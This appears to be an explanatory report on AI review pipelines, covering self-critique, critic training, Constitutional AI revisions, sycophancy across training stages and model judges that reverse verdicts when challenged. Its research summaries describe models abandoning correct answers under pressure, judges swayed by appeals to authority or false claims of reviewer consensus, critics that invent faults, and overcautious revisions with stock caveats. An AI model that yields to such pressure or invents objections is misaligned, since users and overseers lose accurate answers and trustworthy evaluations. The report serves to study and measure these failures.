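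If Gemini had accepted all 18 false rejections, it would have finished with 52 − 18 + 9 = 43 right answers, nine fewer than without any review. If it had also acted on the nine justified objections it ignored, it would have repaired two or three more answers at its success rate of 9 repairs in 32 attempts, and finished with about 45 or 46. Even repairing all nine would only have brought it back to 52, its score without review.

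Tanveer calls Gemini's behaviour "revision inertia". One likely cause is own-answer bias, because Gemini could see its own solution while revising. But of the answers the reviewer rejected, Gemini changed 32 of the 41 wrong ones (78%) and only 3 of the 18 right ones (17%). Own-answer bias alone would not produce such a large difference. Gemini may have checked the objections and recognised the bad ones, or it may have solved each problem again and reached the same result more often on problems it could solve.

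Either way, the protection came from the author, and an operator could remove it without changing the reviewer. A new prompt that tells the author to take every criticism seriously might remove it, and so might training a model to revise, if the training rewards following criticism regardless of quality. The reviewer would then seem much worse, even though its reviews were the same as before.

A short calculation gives the quality of review that a fully compliant author needs. Let p be the share of objections aimed at wrong answers, and s the chance that changing a wrong answer produces the right one. If the author changes its answer after every objection, it gains accuracy only when p × s exceeds 1 − p, which means that

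p > 1 / (1 + s)

In self-review, s was 28%, so at least 78% of the objections had to be justified for a compliant author to gain, but only 69% were. After outside review, s was 50%, which lowered the requirement to 67%, and 96% of the objections were justified.

Stubbornness also has a downside, as a much larger experiment shows. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems in two designs. In one, a planner broke the problem down, a solver answered it, and a separate reviewer advised the solver. In the other, three equal participants discussed a shared answer, and all had to approve it before submission.

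The separate reviewer was more precise, with 86% of its warnings pointing to real errors, compared with 64% in the group discussion. But the solver changed its answer after only 33.6% of the useful warnings, while the group did so after 93.5%. The solver also kept 92% of the right answers that its reviewer wrongly flagged, compared with 71% for the group. Here the loss from ignoring good criticism outweighed the benefit of resisting wrong criticism, and on the first submission the group got 78.6% of the problems right, compared with 72.8% for the pipeline with a separate reviewer.

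The two designs differ in too many ways to prove that compliance caused the gap, and the group used about 50% more tokens. Still, the group changed its answer far more often after a good warning than after a bad one. An author that can distinguish good warnings from bad ones is much better protected than one that only resists or obeys more.

### What a review has to contain

A reviewer asked to find problems will usually report some, and the author may then give them too much weight. The reviewer therefore needs a real option to accept the answer. That option alone doesn't stop false rejections, since Tanveer's reviewers had it and self-review still rejected 59 of 100 solutions.

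The wording of the request also matters. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, which initially answered 84.0% of the common-sense questions correctly. After one round of review, accuracy fell to 74.5% with the prompt that asked the model to judge the answer and find its problems if it was wrong. Accuracy fell to 81.5% with each of the other two prompts, one saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect and the other asking the model to verify the answer and explain its verdict. None of the three prompts raised accuracy on either of the two sets of questions.

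When a draft has a fault, specific criticism helps more than general criticism. Madaan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite reviews to express the opposite opinion. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback, and failed completely when it revised without feedback. The differences were much smaller when the task was to make programs faster, with scores of 27.5 for specific feedback, 26.0 for generic feedback and 24.8 for none. Specific criticism also gives the author something to check, as the causal critiques in Chang and Geng's experiment did.

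A specific criticism can still be false. The objection about the 17 circles was false, even though it was detailed and used a real theorem. An operator can ask the reviewer to quote the faulty step and show a calculation that contradicts it, which at least makes an invented error easier to expose. The reviewer needs the whole solution to do this.

Requiring the author to respond to each point can make it less likely to act on useful criticism. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues required the solver to acknowledge the reviewer's warning, the share of useful warnings that changed its answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The accuracy figures include further attempts after an automatic grader had reported a failure. The solver could satisfy the rule by mentioning the warning and then keeping its answer.

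Placing the warning directly in the text the solver worked from gave a final accuracy of 86.3%, slightly above the original design. But the solver changed its answer after only 22.7% of useful warnings, less often than in the original. Because accuracy rose while uptake fell, an operator should measure both before adopting either change.

### How many rounds to run

Extra rounds help most when a task has many visible requirements that the model can check off. In the sentence-writing task in *Self-Refine*, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round, to 46.7 in the second and to 49.7 in the third. On school mathematics, however, GPT-4's accuracy fell in both the first and second rounds, by 6.5 points in total.

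Each extra round gives the reviewer another chance to object to a right answer, and a model that overweights objections may then abandon it. Keeping all the earlier drafts in context may also increase own-answer bias, because the model sees its earlier answer repeated. No experiment here tested that directly.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) makes a stronger case against extra rounds. The paper counts changed answers in 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, covering both self-review and group discussion. The share of changes that ended in a wrong answer ranged from 53% to 94% across the combinations. The paper argues that adding agents or rounds cannot improve expected accuracy unless this share falls.

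That conclusion doesn't follow, because the share of changes that end in a wrong answer includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't lower accuracy. In Tanveer's self-review, 26 of the 35 changes (74%) ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy would still have risen with three more harmful revisions. In the researchers' data, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes in group discussions of competition mathematics ended in a wrong answer, while accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The researchers suggest that agreement among the agents produced much of that gain.

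Nilayam and colleagues also state that less than 2% of all changes were to answers that were already right. This does not fit their result for GPT-4.1 reviewing its own answers to graduate-level science questions. The model changed 126 of about 580 answers, and roughly 43 of the changes ended in the right answer, yet accuracy fell by two points. Even if a few unreadable replies explain part of the fall, harmful revisions must have been about as common as beneficial ones. The study is therefore good evidence that models often fail to correct their own answers when they revise them, but a poor guide to how often review does harm.

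Its figures also show that some models change their answers after self-review much more often than others. On the same science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 5.2%. A number of review rounds that suits one model may therefore be wasteful or damaging for another.

More recent work has gained accuracy from repeated self-review. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) had small open models solve each mathematics problem eight times, then continue, criticise and correct each solution in four rounds. It used the most common final answer as the result. On a set of 500 problems, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a plain vote among eight solutions. The vote helps because a harmful revision to one solution doesn't change the result if most of the others keep the right answer.

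The criticism itself contributed little of this improvement. When Bilal and colleagues let Qwen rewrite its solutions without a critique, it still scored 55.6%. Across two models and five sets of problems, the critique added 0 to 6.7 points, and the largest gain amounts to two problems out of 30. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving a weak model more chances to work on a solution.

The comparison also equalized the number of starting solutions but not the total computation, and the repeated revisions used much more of it. This matters because critique may not beat simple voting when both get the same number of replies. When Huang and colleagues gave each method nine replies in a 2023 study, a discussion among copies of GPT-3.5 got 83.0% of school mathematics problems right, while a simple majority vote got 88.2%. An operator should try majority voting with the same amount of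 computation before adding more rounds of critique.

More rounds did not reliably improve the 2026 method either. With eight starting solutions on a set of competition problems, Ministral 8B scored 45.0% after two rounds, 35.0% after three, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five. The set is small, so much of this variation may be chance, but these results give no reason to keep adding rounds.

### Signs of failure in the logs

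An operator can spot several of these failures in a pipeline's logs, but confirming most of them requires a sample of questions with known answers.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer rejects more answers than the author usually gets wrong | False rejections | Mark the rejected answers in a sample |
| The reviewer accepts almost everything and paraphrases the solution | It can't find the errors, or it favours a draft labelled as its own | Plant known errors and remove the label |
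| The author acknowledges a critique and returns the same answer | Own-answer bias, or a sound refusal | Compare how often this happens with right and wrong answers |
| The author drops an answer after a vague objection, or switches back a round later | Overweighting of objections, or an answer it was never sure of | Replay a matched control |
| The author keeps replacing one wrong answer with another | It can't solve the problem even with the error pointed out | Try a more specific critique or a stronger author |

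The check in the first row needs very little data. Gemini got 48 of Tanveer's problems wrong, and self-review rejected 59 solutions, so at least 11 of the rejections were false. The actual number was 18, because self-review also missed seven wrong solutions. An operator who knew only Gemini's usual accuracy and the number of rejections could have detected the problem without grading any reviews.

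Uptake would have been a less useful warning sign. Gemini changed its answer after 59% of rejections from self-review and 86% of those from the outside reviewer, but the lower figure could mean either that the reviewer was poor or that the model writing the answers resisted changing them.

A low rate of false rejections in a small sample is also weak evidence that a reviewer is safe to use. The outside reviewer rejected one of 52 right answers, but with a sample that small, its true rate of rejecting right answers could be as high as about 10%. At that rate, an author model that starts at 90% accuracy and always complies with the reviewer would lose nine right answers in every 100 questions. If the review still led it to fix a quarter of its wrong answers, it would gain only two or three.

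## Training a model on critiques and revisions

Anthropic developed the five-step training method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) to make an assistant harmless without paying people to label harmful answers.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that tries to provoke harmful advice. For example, when a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
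2. The same model criticises its draft. The prompt tells it to identify specific ways in which the draft is harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. The model rewrites the draft to remove the harmful content. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions, each guided by a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the revisions, which means training it further to reproduce them. The critiques themselves are not part of this data.
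5. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to each prompt, and a model picks the less harmful one. These choices train a preference model, which scores answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers that score well.

Moving from step 3 to step 4 relies on each revision being better than its draft. Bai and colleagues write that the revision should be more harmless "if all works as expected", but they did not check individual revisions before training on them.

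The researchers scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human judgements. On average, each successive revision scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The critiques contributed little to the improvement, since large models improved their drafts about as much when they rewrote them without a critique. When the researchers read a sample of the critiques, they found that they were often inaccurate or overstated.

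The assumption was also fairly safe in this setting because most of the drafts were harmful, so there were few good answers to spoil. For ordinary requests, Bai and colleagues trained on the helpful model's answers without revising them. A developer who applies the method to general questions, where most drafts are already right, loses this protection.

### What the two biases do to the data

Suppose a developer uses the method on questions with right and wrong answers, and simplifies the last step by marking every revision as preferred to its draft. (Bai and colleagues compared two new answers instead.) The model writes 100 drafts, 80 of them right. The review makes 10% of the right drafts wrong and corrects 20% of the wrong ones.

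This produces 8 pairs that prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and only 4 that prefer a right answer to a wrong one. The other 16 wrong drafts pass the review and so appear to be confirmed. Two thirds of the pairs that differ in correctness therefore train the model to prefer the wrong answer, even though a wrong draft was twice as likely to be corrected as a right one was to be made wrong.

The balance depends on how accurate the drafts are. The table keeps the same two rates and changes only the number of right drafts.

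| Right drafts, out of 100 | Pairs preferring a wrong answer | Pairs preferring a right answer | Wrong drafts that survive | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| 80 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 76 |
| 90 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 83 |

At these rates, the two kinds of pair are equally common when two thirds of the drafts are right. When 95% of the drafts are right, the pairs that prefer a wrong answer outnumber the others by more than nine to one. A developer who repeats the process with each improved model could therefore start with helpful data and end with harmful data, although the rates would probably change as the model improved.

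Surviving errors are a separate problem if the developer treats an unchanged answer as verified. In the 80% case, the verified set contains 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which makes it 82% accurate, barely better than the drafts before review. Some wrong drafts may also become different wrong answers, as many did in Tanveer's experiment. Training on those pairs teaches the model to prefer one error to another.

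Overweighting of objections makes the author change more answers, and own-answer bias makes it change fewer. If own-answer bias halved both rates in the 80% case, 4 pairs would mark a wrong answer as preferred and 2 would mark a right one, still a ratio of two to one, and 18 wrong drafts would remain uncorrected. Making the author less likely to change its answers therefore reduces the number of mislabelled pairs but not their share of the total. That share falls only when the reviewer or the author gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

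In the remaining 88 pairs, the draft and the revision are both right or both wrong. If their wording differs, preference training may reward whatever the revisions have in common, such as extra length or more caveats.

All of this counts labels and doesn't measure how much they would harm a trained model. Work by Bai and colleagues suggests a way to limit that harm. When the model that compared answers reasoned step by step, it gave its choices probabilities near 100%, and the trained assistant's responses became more extreme. The researchers got better results when they limited those probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Weaker labels would reduce the effect of each mislabelled pair, but most labels would still favour the wrong answer.

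### Harmlessness and style

Harmlessness and style have no answer key, so a developer can't count right and wrong revisions in the same way, but part of the argument still applies. A model told to list the ways a draft is harmful may invent a fault in a harmless one. Most drafts on ordinary prompts are acceptable, so there are more chances to make a good answer worse than to fix a bad one.

A revision of this kind can improve one quality while damaging another, as the falling helpfulness scores in *Constitutional AI* show. One overcautious revision does less harm than one wrong answer to a factual question, but the greater danger is that the revisions all err in the same direction. Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large data set, while consistent errors towards caution teach the model to be cautious. Bai and colleagues saw a related problem when they ran reinforcement learning for too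 long. The assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies.

A developer without an answer key can estimate the harmful and beneficial revision rates by having people judge whether each draft in a sample is acceptable, then compare it with its revision without knowing which is which. The share of acceptable drafts that got worse corresponds to the harmful rate, and the share of unacceptable drafts that got better corresponds to the beneficial rate. The sample should include both ordinary and provocative prompts.

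Another option is to train models with and without the revisions and test both, as Kutasov and colleagues did. The comparison shows whether the revisions helped overall, but it won't reveal harms the test doesn't measure.

### What to reward a critic for

Some developers also train the critic. They could reward it whenever the author model revises its answer, which is easy to measure without an answer key, but the critic would get the same reward for ruining an answer as for repairing one. If the author is right 90% of the time and is equally likely to change right and wrong answers when criticised, nine in ten of the changes a critic can cause are to right answers. This reward would favour whatever wording gets the author to revise, whether or not the objection is true. The problem is worse if the author overweights objections, because the critic doesn't need a good argument.

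McAleese and colleagues used a different reward to train CriticGPT. Contractors hid bugs in code and then rated critiques of that code, so they knew at least one real fault that a good critique should find. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to score well. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and raised fewer trivial complaints than ChatGPT did with an ordinary prompt, so it is not an example of a critic that learned to persuade at the expense of truth. It still did both much more often than human reviewers.

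It does show that critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. To control this tradeoff, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose one by its predicted rating plus an adjustable bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus produced more complete critiques but also more false claims. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data. The best setting should depend on how accurate the author is, according to the accounting formula.

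Another of their results could reflect either good criticism or persuasion. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The critic probably found many real errors, but the two groups aren't comparable. The first group contained only answers the critic had objected to, and its reviewers had just read an argument for a lower rating. Showing some reviewers an equally confident but false critique would have measured how much of the difference came from persuasion.

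More recent training methods penalise invented faults directly. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had models criticise their own solutions to mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned the models only on critiques that reached the right conclusion according to the answer key, including those that confirmed a correct solution. In a second stage, GPT-4o scored the models' reflections from 0 to 10, with a heavy penalty for inventing errors in correct steps. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the first stage and 65.1% after the second.

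Wang and colleagues don't report how often reflection changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. They measure effective reflection as the share of reflective phrases, such as those that introduce a check, that occur in responses with a right final answer. If every response contained the same number of these phrases, the measure would equal accuracy, so it would rise with accuracy even if reflection did nothing. The second stage also relies on GPT-4o to recognise an invented error, so a model could be rewarded for unsound reflections that GPT-4o accepts.

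*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids the problem of critic incentives by not training the critic. A larger Qwen model, the teacher, sees the reference answer and criticises a smaller Qwen model's solutions, but only those that the answer key marks wrong or that ran out of space before reaching an answer. The smaller model, the student, rewrites its solution from the last error onwards, then trains on the rewrite without seeing the critique. The teacher never reviews solutions that the key marks right, so the process can't ruin them.

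With this method, the student's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose to 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for the same kind of training without critiques. Giving the student only the reference answer lowered the average by 5.9 points, while giving it only the critique lowered the average by 0.9. The content of a good critique can therefore help more in training than the answer. But the method is meant to improve first answers, and the experiment did not test how the student responds to objections.

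### When models learn to give way

Bad critique data is probably not the only reason models give way. Developers usually build a chat model by pretraining a base model on large amounts of text, then fine-tuning it on example conversations and applying preference training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through these stages using 741 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. At each checkpoint, they gave the model a short moral account, inserted a verdict as its own answer, and had a user either dispute the verdict or make a neutral remark. They then measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after a dispute than after a neutral remark.

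Before the later stages of training, most of the models already changed their verdicts more often when given an opposing opinion. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first part of pretraining. Developers then added data containing instructions, and within 2,000 training steps the effect grew to 59 points. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning, when it rose from 10 to 27 points. Between the base model and the released one, the effect typically changed by about 11 points, rising in some models and falling in others.

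The pattern of which questions a model gives way on most forms mainly in the later stages of training. In one account, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own chat model, which was built from the same base model.

A developer who wants to know where a model is vulnerable should test an earlier checkpoint from the same training route. Huang and Cai used the checkpoint of Tülu 3 70B from just after preference training to pick the 20% of questions where the final model would yield most. 90% of their picks were correct, compared with 50% when they used a related model from the same base.

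Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and reached a partly different conclusion. Base models already leaned towards an answer suggested before the question, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable person's. But they largely kept their correct answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later checkpoint dropped correct answers after this challenge more often than its base model did. The two studies tested mostly different models. Huang and Cai also inserted verdicts that a model might not have chosen, and a model may give these up more easily than a factual answer it reached itself.

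Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured harmful revisions separately in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Users disputed three open models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, sometimes with arguments and citations. The base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers, and the fine-tuned versions abandoned 51% to 61%. Preference training then lowered the rate in two models and raised it from 60.5% to 63.8% in the third. The base-model figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to discard many incoherent replies.

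None of the three studies compares a model trained on critiques and revisions with one trained without them, so they can't show how much mislabelled revisions add to the problem. They do suggest that cleaning up the preference data would leave much of it unsolved. The model that writes the revisions has probably already learned to give in to criticism, and models trained on its revisions will pick up the habit.

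### Rewarding the direction of the change

A model can still learn a bad habit from a data set in which every revision is right. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted competition mathematics problems and then received a standard message that its solution might contain an error. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of two-attempt examples, all ending in a right answer. The table gives the results as percentages of all problems.

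| Fine-tuning examples | Right at first | Repaired | Ruined | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 54.0 |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0 |

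Before any fine-tuning, preference pairs built from the model's revisions would have favoured the wrong answer more than three times as often as the right one. Training on successful corrections made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, presumably because it never saw an example of leaving a right answer alone. Adding such examples nearly eliminated these errors but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. Adding them to the other kind of data stopped both kinds of change.

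Kumar and colleagues also found that a model trained on a fixed set of first answers learned to correct those answers but got worse at correcting its own. Their solution, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. It first trains the model to improve its second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus when the second improves on the first. The original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts, while the accuracy of the model trained with SCoRe rose by about 4.4 points.

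*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on both the first and the final answer. The model gains 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and loses 1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It gains 0.6 for keeping a right answer and loses 0.1 for staying wrong. During training, it receives feedback that opposes, supports or neutrally questions its answer. The type of feedback is chosen at random and the feedback contains no information about the solution, so the model can't learn that a critical tone means its answer is wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 9B, averaged over three sets of science questions and again given as percentages of all questions.

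| Training | Repaired | Ruined | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| ReCrit reward | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| ReCrit reward and a finalising model | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Rewarding only the final answer led the model to correct more wrong answers but also to ruin more right ones, with no net gain. The ReCrit reward nearly tripled the corrections and reduced the number of ruined answers. The evidence for the increase in corrections is much stronger, because the reported percentages suggest only about 620 questions in total, and the drop in ruined answers amounts to about six of them.

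The last row adds a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final answer. Xu and colleagues present this as their complete system. It has the highest accuracy, but it ruins more answers than the untrained model did. When I convert the figures to rates, the version without the finalising model breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 81%, and the complete system at about 72%. The complete system is better for this author, which starts at 47%, but it would probably be worse for a strong one.

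The 4-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern with the ReCrit reward. With the complete system, its accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, and it changed more wrong answers to right ones but also more right answers to wrong ones.

SCoRe and ReCrit use feedback that contains no argument. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to respond to actual arguments against their answers, which the models wrote themselves. A model answers a question, argues against its answer even if it seems correct, decides whether the objection is valid, and answers again. It earns reward for a correct first answer, a correct decision about the objection, and a correct final answer. The penalty is the same for abandoning a correct answer as for rejecting a valid objection. The objections earn no reward, so training doesn't directly push the model to make them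 more persuasive or easier to dismiss.

The researchers then tested the models on 327 questions against 17 challengers, most of them other models. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer when only one side was right.

| Model | Model right, challenger wrong | Model wrong, challenger right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% |
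| Gemma 2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Qwen and Gemma both became much better at keeping right answers but much worse at accepting corrections. Overall accuracy after a challenge still rose, by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng also ran SCoRe for comparison, and it did not reduce how often Qwen abandoned right answers under challenge.

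Some of the gain is better judgement and some is stubbornness. To separate them, one can multiply the odds that a model keeps its answer when it should by the odds that it changes it when it should. A model that ignores the merits of a challenge scores 1, however stubborn it is. Qwen's score rose from 6.0 to 9.1 and Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6, so both became better at distinguishing good challenges from bad ones.

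The extra stubbornness may come from the objections used in training, where the model had to argue against every answer, right or wrong. Discounting objections makes sense when a reviewer objects to everything, but it is a mistake when the reviewer objects only with good reason. On the averages in the table, the trained Qwen does better than the original only if challengers are right in less than about 54% of the disagreements where one side is right. For Gemma, the limit is about 63%. These limits are rough because the rates vary with the challenger. The trained models handled disagreements better than the originals against at least 16 of the 17 challengers, including some stronger models. A developer who plans to pair such a model with a precise reviewer should still measure how many valid corrections the model now refuses.

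## Using a model as a judge whose verdict can be challenged

Developers with thousands of answers to compare can rarely pay people to read them all, so they often use a model instead. Model judges pick the better of two answers for public rankings of language models, score tests that ordinary software can't mark, and supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, three models from different companies classify each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides the cases on which they disagree.

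Most model judges give a single verdict that nobody can challenge. But judges make mistakes, and the losing side may know something the judge missed. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes an exam in which a model proposes marks, an instructor checks them, and students can appeal the mark for any single exchange. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) uses a model to help decide appeals on an e-commerce platform. The appeal succeeded in 19 of its 27 test cases, and those 19 had involved more investigation than the others. Such appeals are useful because they bring in new evidence, but a model judge may also reverse its verdict when an appeal contains none.

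### Stable verdicts that fall when challenged

A verdict is stable if the judge repeats it when asked the same question again. It is robust if the judge keeps it when someone challenges it without new evidence. A developer who only repeats the question measures stability but not robustness.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt is repeated and when the verdict is challenged. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each chose the better answer in 100 pairs from two public benchmarks, giving 200 verdicts. Repeating the prompt changed two of them, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then challenged every verdict, always in favour of the answer the judge had rejected. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some appealed to experts who disagreed, and some gave reasons for the other answer. The judges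 reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% after an appeal to authority.

For 86 of the pairs, the researchers also knew which answer people preferred. The judges had agreed with people in 68% of cases. When challenged, they reversed 45% of these verdicts and 54% of the others, so they were only slightly more willing to give up a wrong verdict than a right one. Because most verdicts had been right to begin with, 64% of the reversals were harmful. At those rates, challenging every verdict would lower agreement with people from 68% to about 55%. (People's preferences are an imperfect standard, so some of the "harmful" reversals may be defensible.)

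The judges' stated confidence did not help identify the verdicts they would later reverse, since it was between 70 and 100 out of 100 for every verdict. Disagreement between the two judges was more informative. They reversed 43% of verdicts on pairs where they had first agreed and 75% on pairs where they had first disagreed, although they had disagreed on only 17 pairs.

When judges reversed their verdicts, their new explanations shared little wording with the old ones. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judges were rationalising the change instead of correcting an error. The difference in wording is weak evidence for this, because a judge that had found a real error would also need new reasons.

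### Unsettling a judge without steering it

Every challenge in this test favoured the answer the judge had rejected, so the test can't show whether the judges moved towards that answer or just away from their own. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a counterbalanced check, in which they chose which answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict. About half of the challenges then supported the judge's original verdict.

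The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts in this check. They finally chose the answer the challenge favoured 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request, so the challenges produced no net movement towards that answer. These figures imply that the judges reversed about 18% of verdicts when the challenge favoured the other answer and about 21% when it favoured the one they had already chosen. The reversals seem to have come from being challenged at all, with little effect from which answer the challenge favoured.

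This is only partly reassuring. A challenger could not have steered these judges to whatever answer it chose, but when there are only two answers, the losing side only needs the judge to reverse its verdict. The winner has no reason to appeal, so the first test is closer to a real appeals procedure than the counterbalanced one.

Challenges in favour of the rejected answer reversed 49% of verdicts in the first test but about 18% in the second, and Dutta and Moharir do not explain the difference. The harm was also smaller in the second test, where agreement with people fell by at most 3.3 points. An operator should not assume that either figure will hold for the same judges with other prompts.

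Some verdicts also depended on when the conversation stopped. When the researchers applied three challenges in a row, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after an appeal to authority, and 18.6% after an argument from evidence.

### Newer judges

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' tasks included deciding whether a text was unsafe, toxic or written by an AI. Without any pressure, the judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt, added irrelevant characters to it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments.

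On questions with two possible verdicts, the judges reversed 14% of their verdicts after a single expression of mild doubt and 32% after a false claim that all the other reviewers disagreed. When the challenger repeated the false claim for ten turns, the judges reversed 25% to 71% of their verdicts, depending on the task.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge without pressure, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it kept an average of just 51% of them in the ten-turn pressure tests. Grok 4.1 with reasoning on was the least stable without pressure, changing 9%, yet it kept 81% under pressure, more than any other judge. With reasoning off, Grok 4.1 kept 65%. The researchers ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models without reasoning, so the ranking may reflect the reasoning settings as much as the models.

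Where the correct verdict was known, 56% to 63% of the reversals after scripted challenges moved away from it. The share was 70% when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation. These percentages show that pressure made the verdicts less accurate overall. They don't prove the study's conclusion that the judges' tendency to yield outweighs any accurate reassessment, because a judge that is right 70% of the time and reverses verdicts at random would also make 70% of its reversals in the wrong direction.

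Scripted challenges reversed 18% to 29% of verdicts on the borderline cases the researchers deliberately chose, but only 12% to 20% on an unfiltered sample from one set of safety questions. The latest models may also do better. GPT-6 Astra almost never changed its moral verdicts in the SycoLens replays, but those replays challenged its own answers, not its judgments of other people's answers.

### The same arguments as a reply and side by side

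Models that give in when challenged in conversation are often quite good at choosing between two conflicting answers. To find out why, Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, presented the same disagreement in two ways. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the other was right in the rest.

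In one condition, the model saw the other model's full reasoning as a user's reply to the first answer. In the other, it saw both answers in a single prompt and had to decide which was correct. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the counterargument.

| First answer | Counterargument as a reply | Both side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45.2% | 31.1% |
| Wrong | 66.4% | 55.7% |

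Seven of the eight models endorsed the counterargument more often when it came as a reply, and for five of them the overall difference was statistically significant. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges that Dutta and Moharir tested. It chose the counterargument in 37.6% of cases when it came as a reply and in 46.1% when it was presented side by side.

Setting the arguments side by side mostly made the models less likely to change their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. It improved their judgement only a little. The difference between how often they abandoned wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones grew from 21.1 to 24.6 points.

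Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the reply contained. When it gave only the other answer, the models abandoned 16.4% of their right answers and 31.7% of their wrong ones. Full reasoning raised these rates to 45.2% and 66.4%. Detailed arguments therefore added nearly as much when they supported a wrong answer (29 points) as when they supported a right one (35 points). A short, casual assertion of the other answer, without reasons, had the largest effect, making the models abandon 75.7% of their right answers and 92.9% of their wrong ones.

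Order matters even when the arguments are identical, probably in part because people tend to object after they notice a mistake, so a model may treat the objection itself as evidence. Own-answer bias has the opposite effect when the model can see its earlier answer, and which effect is stronger varies by model. When Gupta and colleagues put the same wrong or right suggestion before or after the model's answer, Llama 3.1 8B followed it 33 points more often when it came after, while Qwen3 4B followed it 20 points less often. In *Jagged Judges*, swapping two arguments within one prompt changed only 2% to 6% of verdicts, so the larger effect seems to come from one argument being a reply to the other.

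Authorship labels can change a verdict in the same way, since judges favour work labelled as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that, without a label, judges that used the scale properly showed no overall preference for their own work once its quality was taken into account.

### Allowing appeals or freezing verdicts

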